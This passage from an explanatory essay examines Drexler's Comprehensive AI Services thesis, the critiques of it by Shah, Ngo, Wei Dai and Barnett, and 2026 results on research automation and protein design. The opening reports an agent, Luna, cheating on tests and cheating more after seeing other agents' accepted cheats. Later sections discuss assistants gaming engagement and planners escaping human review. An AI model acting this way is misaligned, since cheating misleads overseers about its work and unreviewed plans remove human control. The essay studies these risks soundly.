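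Fixed weights therefore don't guarantee fixed behaviour, because what a model does also depends on what it reads. Drexler's description of a released model as a stable software object is still literally correct, since Luna would be just as likely to cheat on Friday as on Monday if it received the same input. But a developer who tested Luna only on its own would have measured a 7% cheating rate and might have been badly surprised by its behaviour in a team.

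Models differ in how easily bad examples influence them, and developers can test for this before release. In 84 trials, Vaid showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a cheat that had been accepted, and the model reported the faulty test every time. Vaid recommended that developers let agents see other agents' graded work during safety tests. This would make testing a frozen model more informative, though no set of tests can cover everything a model might read.

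### Whether memory is optional

Drexler's reply to the problem of memory is that persistent memory is optional, a point he made in 2023 while discussing how to prevent AI systems from colluding. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published in January 2026, he summarised current practice as "train, then deploy" and wrote that this pattern "can be maintained wherever it is useful". He allowed that people might still build unified agents that learn, act and pursue goals, but claimed that high capability doesn't require such agents.

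This is easy to arrange for some services. A translation system can clear its context after each document, so nothing it reads in one affects the next. Vaid's results with fresh agents suggest that clearing the context can remove most of a bad influence. Operators can also let the system keep notes but have people review them or delete them after a fixed time. In his 2026 essay, Drexler favours learning that people can audit and filter, and a notes file is much easier to audit than a change in the weights.

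The blogger Peter McCluskey reviewed the 2019 report in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019). He agreed that it is often clear whether a program's goal is narrow. A program that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its previous state has a narrow goal, while an agent designed to maximise a company's share price does not. But some narrow programs need to remember things, and he thought memory complicates the judgement. He was fairly confident that machine learning developers could agree on how to classify the cases that matter.

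His examples were the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, whose designers have a commercial reason to give them long-term goals so that they adapt better to each customer. An assistant could answer one question at a time but record which answers bring the customer back. Each answer is a bounded task, and an inspector who looked at any one might find nothing wrong. Over a year, however, the assistant might become very good at keeping the customer's attention, which is a much broader goal than answering questions. To see this, the inspector would have to study the record and how the assistant uses it.

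The commercial reasons for adding memory have grown since McCluskey wrote. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that deployed systems often repeat the same kinds of mistake and are no better on day 500 than on day one. A coding assistant whose training ended in January doesn't know about software released in March, and without memory it may need the same correction a hundred times. Labs also have a technical reason to improve memory. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, writing notes for a later session is much like writing the summary a model needs when a long task outgrows its context, and leading labs already train their models to write these summaries well.

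Drexler is right that operators can leave memory out, but how much performance they lose by doing so varies a great deal. A translation service would lose little by forgetting each document. In the tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, clearing the context after every task would have reduced the model's success rate from 49.4% to 28.8%.

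## Whether general ability requires one agent that can do everything

Drexler argued that even when released systems stay fixed, one AI system can build another, so the collection of systems keeps gaining abilities even if no single system ever has them all.

### Services that develop services

Drexler described general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that standard, a service that can keep developing other services is a kind of general intelligence, even if it can do little else itself.

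Suppose a hospital wants its leaflets in Faroese and no existing service can translate them. The hospital tells a development service what the leaflets are for and how accurate the translations must be. The development service collects 200,000 pairs of matching English and Faroese sentences, sets 2,000 aside for testing, and trains a neural network on the rest. In the first test, the network translates ordinary sentences well but gets 40 of the 500 sentences about doses wrong. The development service finds more medical text and trains a second version, which makes two such errors when tested on new sentences. A Faroese-speaking doctor corrects them and checks a sample of the leaflets, and the hospital starts using the translator.

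The development service can't translate Faroese at any point in the process. It only compares the translator's output with reference translations, as someone who speaks no Faroese could mark a test with an answer key. The translator can't train models, because it only turns one text into another. The development service's weights haven't changed, yet the hospital can now translate Faroese, which it couldn't do a month earlier. If the hospital needs Welsh next, the development service can train another translator.

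A development service could also build a better development service. Drexler accepted that people might naturally call this self-modification if the new code automatically replaced the old, but he thought self-modification was a misleading default picture of how AI improves. An AGI agent would need the same development functions, but they would be inside the agent, where people could not easily inspect the steps or test the parts separately.

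The hospital example works because the correct answers are known. A developer can build a system for a task it can't do itself only if it can tell whether the system works. Translation and Go allow such checks, but nobody has a set of correct answers for advice on an unprecedented political crisis. Drexler would rely on feedback from people, models that predict what people would approve of, and rival systems that criticise each other's proposals. These would help, though a good critic of political advice needs to understand a great deal about politics. His argument is strongest for tasks whose results are easy to check.

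### Shah's summary and his objection

Shah explained Drexler's model by starting with how AI researchers work. They take a problem, choose a range of solutions to search, define success, and use an optimisation method to find a system that does the task. As AI takes over these steps, research produces better tools, which speed up research. Shah called this recursive technological improvement, to distinguish it from an agent improving itself. On Drexler's model, it should arrive before any powerful AGI agent.

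Since creating a service is also a task, Shah counted the collection of services as generally intelligent. He compared the individual services to vehicles. Engineers optimise a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and neither is a "generally capable vehicle". Similarly, strong pressure to do one bounded task well should make a service less likely to spend effort on elaborate long-term plans.

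Shah doubted that this division of labour would last. He thought deep learning had shown that end-to-end training, in which a single network learns a whole task from raw input to final output, works better than a system that people have divided into parts. A speech translator, for example, might use one program to transcribe the speech, another to translate the transcript and a third to read the translation aloud. If the speaker is sarcastic, the transcript may lose the tone, so the translation program never receives it. A single network trained on the whole task could learn to use the tone.

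Shah still expected comprehensive services to come first, since structured systems need less computing power. But he expected a single AGI agent to outperform those services at most tasks once developers could build one.

### The emails on integration

Shah and Drexler discussed the objection by email, and Shah published edited extracts with Drexler's permission. Drexler thought the supposed efficiency of a single agent was an "illusion of simplicity". An agent that can plan a chemical synthesis and steer a car must contain something that does each of these, plus something that coordinates them. Combining them in one agent hides the complexity without removing any. Whatever mechanism integrates abilities inside an agent could presumably integrate separate services too. Services might exchange information as strings of numbers that people can't read, and developers might jointly train services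 that often work together.

Drexler also thought that end-to-end training made sense for one task but not for a broad set of tasks with varied inputs, outputs and measures of success. A system would do better with components that had learned from a wider range of situations. His report gives the example of a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A self-driving car that learned only from roads might handle it badly, so it would benefit from a model of human behaviour developed elsewhere.

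Drexler expected few direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and celestial mechanics. He attributed this to the tasks themselves and thought it would hold even for a mind without human limits.

Shah replied that in computer vision, language processing and robotics, researchers had made large gains by replacing modular systems with end-to-end learning. He added that academics who move between fields often make contributions that specialists miss, and that our intuitive understanding of other people is much better than psychologists' explicit theories. People divide large projects into parts, but he suspected that they do so because their brains are small. He granted that a structured system would cope better with situations unlike those in its training, and limited his claim to performance on a particular task, given enough data, computing power and model capacity.

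This evidence doesn't quite address Drexler's point. End-to-end training has succeeded on vision, translation and robot control separately, which doesn't show that a vision system would benefit from learning Greek. But Drexler chose fields that are unusually far apart, and his case would have been harder to make with mathematics and physics. One reader suggested an experiment that would connect the internal layers of a network that plays Mario to those of a network that translates Greek, train both, and check whether the connections grow strong.

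Shah had a better reply about safety, arguing that closer integration makes it harder for people to see what information passes between services. Drexler had claimed this visibility as one of the main advantages of his model. If services exchange unreadable numbers and train together, they may match a single agent's performance but become nearly as opaque.

Shah eventually divided the dispute into two questions. The first was whether advanced systems would be modular and transparent or integrated and opaque. He and Drexler disagreed about this, because Shah expected integrated systems to gradually replace modular ones. The second was whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals in the way that makes AGI agents dangerous. Shah wasn't sure they disagreed much about this. He thought it reasonable to expect even integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks, but he worried that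 training might produce a system that searched for ways to achieve a goal of its own.

This division matters for Drexler's thesis because he could be wrong about modular systems and still be right that high ability doesn't require an agent with open-ended goals.

### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that it is hard to make sure each service is safe if the services are powerful, and hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent if they are weak.

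Ngo used his own post to illustrate the trouble with weak services. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and essays, drew on much of what he knew, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide this work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. He didn't object to modules as such, but he thought requiring people to understand what each one does would be very uncompetitive. Without that requirement, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service. He added that people use mostly the same faculties for most tasks, so developers might find it cheaper to merge services that need similar faculties.

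Among powerful services, he worried most about the system that combines the others. To carry out an arbitrary project, it would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to monitor complex plans for as long as they took. He also described a company in which one AI recommends strategy and another carries it out. If the chief executive can't improve on either AI's work, the owners have little reason to keep paying one. They may then merge the two systems and tell the result to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

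Shah answered some of this in the comments, arguing that a system with broad understanding can still do bounded work, as translation shows. He added that a person could remain in charge roughly as a driver using Google Maps does, following nearly all the directions but refusing to turn onto a closed road. Ngo thought such a person would be more like a board of directors, with the AI as chief executive. They agreed that the crux was how well complex tasks can be divided.

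The dilemma is less severe for a translation service, whose knowledge does little to make it unsafe because its task ends once the text is translated. Ngo's overseer is a much harder case for Drexler, because its task may last for years and consists largely of directing other systems.

### Wei Dai's question

Drexler expected people to have time to build strong defences with superintelligent services before they faced AGI agents. Wei Dai asked Shah why nobody would assemble services into an agent, or hire services to design one, as soon as this became possible.

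Shah first answered on Drexler's behalf that nobody would need to build a unified agent, since services could already do anything an agent could. Shah didn't believe this, because he expected unified agents to work better. Dai replied that if agents were no more capable than services, Drexler would hardly have needed to discuss special defences against them.

Shah then suggested that agents might be harder to build. Existing methods train systems to do well over a limited period, and it was unclear how they could produce an agent that plans over a very long one. But Drexler's model includes services that make long-term strategic plans. Dai imagined someone taking such a planner, removing the features that make its plans easy for people to review, and sending the plans straight to machines that carry them out. Dai asked what would stop this system from producing a plan that killed everyone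 if someone told it to cure cancer.

Shah replied that the dangerous steps would then belong to the plan and not to the planner's own goals, which should make them easier to find and fix. He admitted that he couldn't really say why. Dai asked whether this was an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed that it was important and said the arguments weren't strong enough to persuade everyone.

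In his report, Drexler concedes part of Dai's point. He writes that services would lower the barriers to building AGI, that many people want to build it, and that they probably will unless someone actively prevents them. He also sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. His case therefore depends on services becoming good enough at defence before anyone assembles a dangerous agent.

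Dai doubted that the services would arrive in a convenient order, because many that increase risk need only narrow technical skill, while those that reduce it may need general reasoning. He asked how anyone would build a service to predict the social disruption from a new technology, given how few past cases there are to learn from. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah had no detailed answer. The difficulty is again the lack of known correct answers, and it affects the services that Drexler most needed for safety.

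### One model for many services

At Drexler's London talk in 2018, someone asked whether a system that combined general learning with universal competence would be more useful than a system with only one of them. Drexler replied that "agents are great" and that the question was what kind to build and for what scope. He found general learning algorithms very plausible, but he didn't think it was coherent to train one system on everything in the world. He asked what reward would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and why anyone should think of that as one task.

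Large language models partly settled the question by showing that one system could acquire more abilities from one kind of training than Drexler had expected. Predicting the next word is a single objective, and a model can practise it on both a chemistry textbook and Homer. Tennis-playing robots need more than text, however, and developers still use further training to make a model good at particular jobs.

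Matthew Barnett, who studies the pace and economics of AI progress, made this criticism in 2023. He thought the report had missed the importance of foundation models, large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Developers usually adapt one by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on examples of the new task. Barnett had understood the report to say that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this.

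He illustrated the difference with invented prices. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. In this case, companies can automate almost nothing for a long period, after which they can quickly automate almost everything.

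Barnett expected the high initial cost to leave only a few firms making the best foundation models. Since most important AI systems would descend from those models, a flaw in one could spread throughout the economy. He still expected some specialisation, because a small model built for translation costs less to run than one that could manage a company. He also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AI systems instead of one huge system that acts as a unit.

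Foundation models change the hospital example too. A development service today would probably start with a general model already trained on some Faroese, and the service might itself be a copy of that model. The service could then translate, and the translator could help to train models. Drexler's argument still holds, since he claimed only that a developer doesn't need the ability it develops, but the example no longer describes the easiest way to get a translator.

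Drexler reviewed his report in the same year and conceded a good deal. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that a single general technology could provide many services. He said that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that their development seemed likely. He also accepted that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument about complexity, because they showed how one system could have a broad range of abilities.

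Drexler kept his main conclusion. Developers were using general models for focused tasks, and he argued that generality makes specialisation easier. He knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than a group of task-focused systems with the same abilities. This reasonably defends the claim that agents are optional, but it gives up much of the claim that they are harder to build.

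### Automated research and protein design in 2026

Two reports that OpenAI published in November 2026 bear on the dispute. The first, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), concerns the use of coding agents in AI research, which Drexler had expected to be automated piece by piece. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

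| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that required monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that required writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI considered humans "still central to AI development".

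These figures support Drexler's account of how research becomes automated. AI is speeding up the development of AI although no agent can yet do the whole job, and people still do much of what the agents can't. The figures are weaker evidence on whether the systems will be modular, since a single general agent could also be good at some tasks and poor at others. They don't support the idea that specialised services would automate research before general systems appeared, because coding agents built on general models are doing much of the work.

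The second report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, tests general models against specialised ones more directly. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the report's two rounds of laboratory experiments. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had reported a 19% success rate, though in different experiments.

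In the second round, the GPT-6 models redesigned sequences in existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for nanobodies, which are very small antibodies, 128 attached to their targets. So did 179 of 272 fragments based on therapeutic antibodies.

The first round supports Drexler's view on modularity, because the general model worked as one component alongside specialised ones. Results on MotifBench, a computer benchmark that tests whether a design includes a required structural feature, suggest the opposite. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but a newer internal OpenAI model produced successful designs 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Shah predicted this pattern, in which a specialised system leads at first and a more general one later overtakes it.

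On Shah's question about long-term goals, the protein work is closer to Drexler's picture. The general model received a target and produced a design, which completed its task, even though it could also write software or translate a leaflet.
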